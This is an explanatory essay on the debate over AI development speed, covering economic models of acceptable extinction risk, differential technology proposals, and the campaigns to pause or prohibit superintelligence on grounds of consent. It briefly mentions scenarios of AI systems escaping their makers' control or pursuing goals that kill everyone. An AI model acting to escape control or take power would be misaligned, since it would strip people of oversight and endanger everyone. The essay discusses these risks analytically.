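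On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans would and should hand over authority to AI safely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputed it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Amodei called it absurd to say that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reply, in which he said that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions. He thought that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He was more willing to let machines take over particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing drugs.

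The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* set this beside his late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be leaders and would give orders to humans. He could have expected this without wanting it, but the prediction is close to the belief Ball describes, that the outcome is coming whether anyone likes it or not.

Executives at Anthropic's rivals also rejected handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people shouldn't accept it. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that people should always control the future and that this "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's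 president, wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recalls that Altman sounded different in 2017, when he wrote that humans could merge with machines or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. He may have changed his mind, but by late 2026 executives also had commercial and political reasons to reassure the public. If Ball is right about competition, though, their sincerity matters less than their willingness to limit what they build. A company that hands every decision to its software because its rivals do will lose control even if everyone who works there hates the idea.

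### Choosing a direction as well as a speed

Some people who like technology but fear parts of it would rather change the order in which inventions arrive. In a 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom called this "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from the dangerous ones.

Suppose a terrorist group could build a deadly new virus in ten years, and a vaccine system to stop it would be ready in fifteen. The world would be exposed for five years. If all research went twice as fast, the virus would come after five years and the vaccine after seven and a half, shortening the exposure to two and a half years. Accelerationists can fairly count this as a benefit of speed. But if vaccine research alone went twice as fast, the vaccine would arrive before the virus and there would be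 no exposure. Delaying the virus by five years would also prevent the exposure.

Jonas Sandbrink and his co-authors developed the idea in 2022. They pointed out that one technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, defending people against it, or replacing it. For a powerful AI system, examples might be tools for reading its internal states, stronger security for the computers it could attack, and a narrower program that does the same useful work.

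Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, used a similar idea to reply to e/acc in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that needless delay is harmful. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might become a new kind of mind that outcompetes ours. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. This approach would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others. His examples included cleaner indoor air, vaccines, more secure software and systems that let readers add corrections to misleading posts.

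Buterin cares about decentralization because, like Hanson, he distrusts powerful world government. He also fears a future in which kind machines keep humans as pets, and hopes people can avoid it by linking their brains closely to computers.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed a method of training AI systems on human judgements, partly to make the systems safer. The method then helped turn language models into popular products, and the success of ChatGPT intensified the AI race. Defense can also take longer to deploy than attack, because a software company has to protect every customer, while an attacker needs only one who hasn't updated.

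Better defenses may not be ready in time either. Buterin had started by choosing direction over speed, but in a follow-up essay in January 2025 he also wanted a way to slow down if superintelligence was only a few years away. He suggested building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

### Gebru and Torres against both camps

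Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the argument about pace wrongly assumes that anyone should build artificial general intelligence, a system meant to do almost any intellectual task. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they argue that a group of overlapping movements taught the AI industry to see such a system as the way to utopia. TESCREAL stands for those movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

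Gebru and Torres trace this utopia back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the new movements still rank people by intelligence, and that talk of saving or benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for people they harm now, such as badly paid data labelers and people whom biased systems treat unfairly. Torres groups the accelerationists with those who fear extinction, because both believe that superintelligence will decide everything.

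An idea's origins can't show that it is false. Huxley's beliefs about heredity have no bearing on whether a machine is likely to kill everyone. The label also covers both people who would abolish regulation and people who would ban superintelligence by treaty. Someone can worry about the pace of AI without belonging to any of these movements, as Littlejohn does.

The practical part of Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry. Nobody can list everything a system meant for all tasks will do, so they think nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They want researchers to build systems for defined purposes and test each one against its purpose. Companies do test general systems for particular dangers, and those tests find real problems, but passing them is little evidence of safety in situations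 the testers didn't think of.

This would allow medical AI to advance quickly while work on general systems stopped, which would partly address Andreessen's concern for patients. But it would also prevent most of what Sutton and the e/acc writers hope for. The Nation asks a related question about the plan to merge with machines, which is who will own the computers that run the digital minds. If a few companies own them, everyone else's continued existence could depend on those companies.

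## Economic models of how much risk growth is worth

AI could make people healthier and much richer, and economists have tried to estimate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for those gains. Estimates from a single model can range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on its assumptions, several of which are moral.

### Jones's planner

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out this model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. An imaginary planner decides, on everyone's behalf, how many years to use a powerful AI system. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the risk figure, and he chose a growth rate five times the usual American one to give AI the benefit of the doubt. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive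 at once and that survivors then live at the new level of consumption forever.

If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, T the number of years and c₀ today's consumption, the planner wants to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is utility, the welfare a person gets from a year at the new level of consumption. Population size and the weight given to future years don't affect the answer, because they multiply the gains and losses equally.

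The planner should continue for another year as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from the $10 million that economists typically put on the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. At the start, a 1% risk costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and brings 10% growth, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to money, and the planner stops when v reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year, it costs the equivalent of 12% from the beginning, and the planner never starts.

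### How much the curvature of utility matters

The curvature of utility is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often measure it with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether a person goes from $20,000 a year to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, so welfare has an upper limit no matter how rich a person gets.

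If today's average consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c for logarithmic utility, and v = 7c − 1 when γ is 2. In the logarithmic case, v reaches 10 when ln c is 4, at which point people are about 55 times as rich as now. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years of a 1% annual risk is about 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

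| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI use | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times today's | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for 1.5 applies Jones's formula to the value that *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, the planner would accept some risk to gain wealth, but far less than in the logarithmic case.

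These figures are for a person with average American consumption. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, because extra money benefits them more. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI carries a 2% risk each year. The average American would not use it at all. Someone who consumes half as much would value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, and by the same formula would want to use the AI until they were about 70% richer, at a 10% risk to everybody. A planner has to either keep the poorer person poor or expose the average American to a danger she would refuse, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose preferences should count.

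When γ is 2 or more, even limitless wealth would justify little risk. On the scale that Jones uses, death is worth 0, a year of average American life today is worth 6, and no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 7. If living standards would otherwise never rise, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction (about 14%) to reach that ceiling at once. But growth of 2% a year would provide half of the gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to 7%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to favor a higher γ.

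### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

An AI that could speed up growth so much would probably also find cures for diseases. In a second version of the model, Jones's planner decides once whether to switch the AI on, and all the risk of extinction comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half. The table shows the largest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

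| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the planner measures them in the same units as extinction. Extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year at the same level of consumption, apart from discounting. Discounting and mortality together make each year count for about 2% less than the one before, so the whole future is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years. Halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5% and raises the total by a third, to about 67 years. The planner would accept a risk of extinction of up to about 25% for that gain, even if nobody got any richer.

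When AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But Jones finds that such a planner accepts more risk when AI also halves mortality. With a very low discount rate, the planner would take a 91% risk of extinction to get infinite consumption and longer lives.

This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument that anyone who cares about the distant future should put safety first, but Jones's planner has to choose now or never. If the same cures could arrive after fifty years of safety research, a planner who barely discounted the future would lose very little by waiting. The result also depends on counting total welfare. The model's birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. Jones gives a simpler example in which a fixed number of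 people are born each year and everyone lives to the same age. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would take up to a 50% risk of extinction to do so. Someone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself would accept less risk.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, since it also ends everything the survivors would have gone on to do. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

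The planner could also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues that even a selfish society should spend a lot. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how far spending could reduce it. On average the best policy was to spend about 8% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or spending would reduce it too little. In an economy growing at 10% a year, giving up 8% of output would only set people back about a year.

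### When to stop waiting

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay using AI until researchers can no longer make it safer. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow for a pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had led it to find the best option nearby instead of the best one overall. With the error corrected, a pause is optimal in some cases.

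Binder's 2021 rule, which Bostrom cites, is to launch superintelligence once the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard, the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. The chance of a good future is S × p, where S is the chance that humanity avoids every other catastrophe until the launch and p is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a year lowers S by the background hazard and raises p through safety research, so S × p is highest when the two percentage changes cancel out.

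Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk, research reduces that risk by a tenth every year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the first year, research cuts the risk by two percentage points, so waiting is clearly better. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the best time to launch is after roughly 30 years, when the risk is down to about 1%. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good future from 80% to about 96%.

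Someone who cared only about people now alive would launch sooner. About 0.9% of people die each year from ordinary causes, which together with the background hazard makes the yearly chance of missing the benefits about 1%. By the same calculation, they should launch after about eight years, when the risk has fallen to about 9%. A government that thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would also want to launch then, even though humanity as a whole would do better to keep waiting. Bostrom's 2026 model calculates launch dates for people now alive in much more detail.

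Binder's rule always recommends launching eventually, however dangerous superintelligence is. If the background hazard never falls, something else will eventually destroy humanity, so even a poor chance of permanent safety is better than none. If research has stopped helping, the rule recommends launching immediately, even at a 90% risk. This follows only if superintelligence is the only way to remove the other dangers and nothing before the launch has any value. But with a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect another thousand years without superintelligence, and most people would think those years are worth something.

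### Aschenbrenner's argument for growing through the danger

Binder's example treats the background hazard as constant, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) that economic growth could reduce it. In his model, consumption increases risk because it brings more powerful technology, while spending on safety reduces risk. The outcome depends mainly on how the risk changes when consumption and safety spending grow in the same proportion.

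If the risk falls, humanity will become safe without special effort. If it rises moderately, people can still become safe by spending a growing share of their income on safety. If it rises steeply and safety research gets harder too quickly, a catastrophe is eventually unavoidable. A moderate rise produces the "time of perils" that Bostrom cites, in which faster growth increases the danger at first but improves the odds of surviving it.

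Aschenbrenner's later paper with the economist Philip Trammell gives two reasons why speed might help. The simpler one is that people spend less time in danger. If a stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 10% if the stage lasts a century and about 5% if it lasts fifty years.

The other reason depends on the curvature that made Jones's planner so cautious. Rich people gain little from more consumption, so they will give up a lot of it for safety. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, when γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. The total risk over all future time is then finite, and humanity has some chance of lasting. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain in the end. This result holds even if the planner doesn't care about the distant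 future, because people who are rich and expect a good life have selfish reasons to want safety.

In a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the hazard reaches 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around the middle of this century. It puts humanity's chance of surviving from now on at 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's reckoning that would be an enormous benefit, but it is much smaller than the gain from safety research in the Binder example. Both results depend heavily on their inputs.

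Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that standing still is dangerous. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world kept returning to 1924, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

### Why faster AI might still be more dangerous

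The argument for speed works best for state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's term for the danger of living with a technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. Much of the worry about AI concerns transition risk, the danger of developing or introducing something new. Doubling the speed of development halves the time each stage takes, but it may also raise the hazard per year. If the annual hazard doubles, the total risk stays the same, as it does in Jones's model for any given amount of AI progress. If the annual hazard quadruples, the total risk doubles. The annual hazard could easily more than double if hurried researchers skip tests, or if new systems appear before anyone understands the last ones.

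When both kinds of risk are present, one speed may minimize the total. Suppose that at today's speed a dangerous stretch of technology would carry a state risk of 5% and a transition risk of 1.25%, for a total of 6.25%. State risk is inversely proportional to speed, and we assume here that transition risk is proportional to it. Doubling the speed then lowers the total to 5%, but quadrupling it brings the total back to 6.25%, and going eight times as fast raises it above 10%.

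Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, write that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". They criticize earlier models, in which stopping is perfectly safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes their statement that the safest rate can also be finite, but still concludes that caution belongs in steering and not in braking. That conclusion doesn't follow, because slowing down reduces the risk if AI is already advancing faster than the safest rate, and we can't tell from the model whether it is.

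The newsletter Faster, please!, in *AI acceleration*, similarly took the 2024 paper as a warning that slowing AI might be the biggest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about accelerating every technology together, including the protective ones, and they also give an example in which accelerating only some technology is disastrous. In that example, the hazard is the power of dangerous technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents safety tools that improve on their own schedule. If the power grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, humanity's chance of lasting is about 14%. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. Hastening AI while alignment research continues at its old pace is much closer to this example than to accelerating every technology together.

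Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument is not a case against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They note that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and say that their paper does not support that view.

It is doubtful that real governments would behave like the planner. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that they may do so however rich they are. A wealthy government can care deeply about its citizens' lives and still conclude that it needs more missiles. If so, getting rich wouldn't be enough to end the time of perils, and countries would also have to improve their relations with each other.

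Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make a moral judgement in choosing what to measure. They mostly ask whether humanity ever suffers a catastrophe, which suits someone who cares mainly about a very long future. But suppose a catastrophe is certain eventually. A world that stopped at a technology with a 0.01% annual risk of catastrophe would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced until the risk was 0.1% would last 1,000. Their measure rates the two equally because neither has any chance of lasting forever, though most people would surely prefer the extra 9,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases.

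### Speed limits and the value of waiting to learn

The planners in these models know the odds. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do when nobody knows whether a technology is good or bad. People learn by doing, when they build and use the technology on a larger scale, and by waiting, while researchers study what already exists or side effects slowly appear. Learning by doing is dangerous because people in this model can't undo an increase in scale, but waiting delays any benefits.

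Waiting can be valuable even when a technology looks promising. Suppose scaling it up has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Going ahead today is worth 20 units on average. If people wait a year, any later good or harm counts for 10% less, but they might find out whether the technology is good or harmful. If they are sure to find out, they will go ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 60, or 54. Even a one-in-ten chance of finding out makes waiting worth 21.6, slightly more than going ahead today. Economists call this benefit an option value, because people who wait can still decide not to go ahead, but it disappears if they can learn only by building the technology.

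The company developing the technology probably also knows more about it than the regulator does and is more willing to take risks. It might keep a large share of the profits if all goes well, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can deal with this by setting an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. It then raises the limit faster or slower as evidence comes in.

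This policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes slower, it must have seen a reason for caution, and since it likes risk more than society does, society should welcome that caution. The guarantee depends on companies being more eager than society to move fast, so it wouldn't cover a company that held back a useful technology because it feared lawsuits.

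Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. The second property matters because a company that expects the rules to change can act strategically to influence the new ones. The same kind of policy works if, as in Binder's model, waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

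Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They don't say that AI already needs a speed limit. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, before AI companies paused some of their own training that summer.

The remark is fair as a point about learning by doing, since nobody could have discovered what the later models do by studying those of 2023 for a few more years. But a good outcome doesn't show that going ahead was wise. In the example above, people who scale up at once will be right 60% of the time, but they should still wait if they have a decent chance of learning more. To apply Koh and Sanguanmoo's own standard to the letter, we would need to know how likely serious harm looked in 2023 and how much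 researchers could have learned during the pause.

They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. A regulator would also need to measure how far a company has scaled up, and computing power is at best a rough measure because better algorithms can do more with the same chips. Their model rests on the moral judgement that society's gains can make up for its losses. If the expected benefits are large enough, the regulator will raise the limit, even if the people most likely to be harmed never agreed to it.

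## The call to prohibit superintelligence, and the argument from consent

The planners in these economic models gamble with everyone's lives without having to ask permission. Since 2023, a growing campaign has accused AI companies of doing the same in reality. The campaigners first asked for a six-month pause, and many now want an indefinite ban on superintelligence. They argue that the gamble is a bad one, and some also think that even a good gamble would be wrong, because the people whose lives are at stake haven't agreed to it.

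### From a six-month pause to a ban

The campaign's first big document was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to spend that time writing shared safety rules, and independent experts to check that everyone followed them. If the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to make them.

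The letter had about 27,500 signatures by early May 2023, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The organizers conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the signatories disagreed about some things and that somebody maliciously added false names to an early version of the list.

No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the United States and China were still refusing to slow AI through regulation in the autumn of 2026.

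In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest movement PauseAI. Its members want an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, to let developers train powerful general AI systems only if they can guarantee safety. A year later they held protests in thirteen countries. Meindertsma cited as precedents the treaties that protected the ozone layer and banned blinding laser weapons.

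Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They mean the title literally. They argue that nobody knows how to choose a superintelligence's goals, and that one with goals its makers didn't choose would probably kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. A reader who accepts this hardly needs an argument about consent to oppose building superintelligence, since doing so would have almost no chance of turning out well.

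Signing the next document, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, required less agreement about the danger. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement was released on 22 October 2025 and that its supporters also included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement's website later listed 71,390 signatures.

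In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In late November, after Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving, Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari repeated the call for a pause and a ban, as Common Dreams reported. That weekend, campaigners marched in London against the risk of extinction from AI.

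### What each proposal would forbid

| Proposal | What people could no longer do | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Train systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| PauseAI, since May 2023 | Train the most powerful general systems | Developers can guarantee safety |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or publish research on more powerful AI methods | No date |
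| Statement, October 2025 | Develop superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Develop or deploy superintelligence; for a time, develop advanced AI | No date for the ban; federal safety rules for the pause |
| "Hardwired" pause, October 2026 | Make chips that can train frontier models | About ten years |

The Statement is the easiest of these to sign because it specifies so little about what would have to stop. Developers can't be sure in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. To enforce a ban, a government has to forbid something it can measure, such as the number of chips a developer holds or the size of a training run, and set the limit low enough to leave a margin for error. People who sign the Statement can expect very different results, from the cancellation of a single project to the closure of most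 of the AI industry's research departments.

All of these proposals would let people keep using AI. The 2023 signatories wanted a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed the systems it already had. More than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed the hardwired pause. Under it, factories would switch from making today's chips to making "inference-only" chips, which can run an existing model but are of little use for training a new one.

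### Why a good bet can still wrong someone

Suppose a stranger breaks into a sleeping man's house with a revolver that has a hundred chambers and one bullet. The stranger spins the cylinder, aims at the man and pulls the trigger. If the gun doesn't fire, he leaves a million dollars on the table. At Jones's figure of $10 million for a life, a 1% risk of death costs the sleeper $100,000, so his average gain is nearly $900,000. Almost everyone would still say that the stranger wronged him, even if the gun didn't fire and he enjoyed the money.

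The stranger might have made the man better off, but he had no right to make that bet with another person's life. The argument from consent applies this to AI:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everybody to a risk of death.
2. Hardly any of these people have agreed to it.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, even if the odds favor them, unless some special justification applies.
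4. AI companies have no such justification.

Moral rules of this kind, which forbid an act whatever good it might do, are called deontological. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "deontologically evil" to build something that might kill everyone.

A person can accept the first premise without thinking that disaster is likely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and many people would consider even a 1–2% chance serious. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the premise entirely. She told her followers that there is no risk of superintelligence coming, and that the danger lies in the people who control today's systems.

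In his 2026 analysis, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for a condition that would be fatal without treatment. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because, he argues, doing nothing also kills. But surgeons need their patients' consent, however good the odds. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would almost certainly save him, and the doctors have to respect that even if they think he is dying needlessly. Doctors may operate without consent if a patient is unconscious and nobody knows his wishes, but most people are able to say whether they consent to the development of superintelligence.

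### What makes ordinary risks acceptable

People impose risks of death on one another all the time, and few think it is wrong to do so by driving. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500 Americans. Over a lifetime the risk is nearly one in a hundred, and some of those who die are pedestrians who never learned to drive.

Someone who puts the danger from superintelligence at 1% could fairly point out that Americans already live with a risk of that size from driving. To persuade that person, people who argue from consent can't rely on the number alone and have to explain how driving is different.

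The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that a person may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving comes fairly close to meeting this standard. Most people who face the danger also cause it, and nearly everybody benefits from roads, if only because ambulances and food deliveries use them. Voters can replace the politicians who set the speed limits. A driver who injures someone has to pay, usually through insurance, and after each crash there are still people alive who can redesign the junction.

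AI development does much worse by the same standard. A few thousand people do the frontier work, so each of them exposes more than a million others to the risk. Those others might gain enormously if all goes well, but they have no assurance of a share. The developers would die in a catastrophe too, which makes them less like the stranger with the revolver and more like a pilot who flies passengers through a storm. But the developers chose the risk, and the best paid of them become very rich while taking it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to receive compensation or to learn from what happened.

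Vaccines usually require consent from the patient or a parent, but the live oral polio vaccine can reach people who never consented, because the weakened virus can spread from a vaccinated child. Very rarely, the virus can also regain its strength. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the vaccine paralyzed about eight people a year in the United States, some of whom had only been near a vaccinated child. Health officials accepted this because polio itself had once paralyzed thousands of Americans a year. By 2000, with the wild virus long gone from the country, they had switched to an injected vaccine that can't spread.

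The officials could justify imposing this risk because it was tiny and well measured, it replaced a much larger one for the same population, and they could withdraw the vaccine when the balance changed. Drug companies also test a vaccine on volunteers before the public receives it. Nobody could test a superintelligence that could escape its makers' control on volunteers alone, because its first real test would expose everyone to the risk.

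### Opinion surveys on the speed of AI

In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release announcing its Statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". Pollsters have asked some Americans about the speed of AI, but nobody has polled all of humanity.

- Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about 2,400 American adults in the spring of 2023 whether they would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research. Of these, 51% said yes and 25% said no.
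- In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked about 1,000 American voters, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, whether they would prefer to slow AI development down or speed it up. Slowing down won by 72% to 8%.
- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Mowshowitz gives the result in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as 64% in agreement with the Statement's position and 5% for the status quo. The 64% combined people who wanted proof of safety and control before anyone built superhuman AI with people who wanted nobody to build it at all.

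All three point the same way, though the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for tighter control of AI and chose their own questions. The gap between 51% and 72% also shows how much the answers depend on the options offered. Someone with mild doubts may well prefer "slow down" to "speed up" without wanting a halt.

A poll question about proving safety first doesn't mention what people might give up by waiting. Support might fall if the pollster added that about 620 million people will die of all causes over the next ten years and that superintelligence might have saved many of them, and it might rise if the pollster quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. A good survey would include both points.

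Americans also can't consent on behalf of people in other countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. This suggests that a worldwide survey might give a different answer from an American one, though the question wasn't about superintelligence or speed.

Even a large majority in favor of building superintelligence wouldn't satisfy the strict form of the argument. If nine people in ten agreed to the risk, more than 800 million would still face it against their will. The Statement's second condition is looser because it requires only strong public support, but it doesn't specify how strong that support must be or which public must give it.

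### The burden of proof

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to show that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" before training resumed. They also thought the required confidence should grow with a system's possible effects. Mowshowitz also puts the burden of proof on developers when he writes that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone.

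The phrase comes from criminal law, where it protects the accused, and it is less strict than it sounds. If a jury may convict when it is 99% sure, a laboratory that was 99% sure its system was safe would pass the same test. No safety agency would call the system safe, because a 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The second part of the signatories' demand matters more, because it implies a far higher standard for a superintelligence than for a chatbot.

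People who want to forbid something usually have to justify it. An author, for example, doesn't have to prove that a book is harmless before publishing it. But a company that wants to sell a new heart drug has to provide evidence that it's safe first, because other people would bear the harm and can't judge the danger for themselves, and both reasons also apply to superintelligence.

A developer might object that nobody can meet this burden. The most convincing evidence about how a superintelligence behaves with real power would come from giving it that power. If researchers can't find a substitute for that test, a rule that demands proof amounts to a prohibition.

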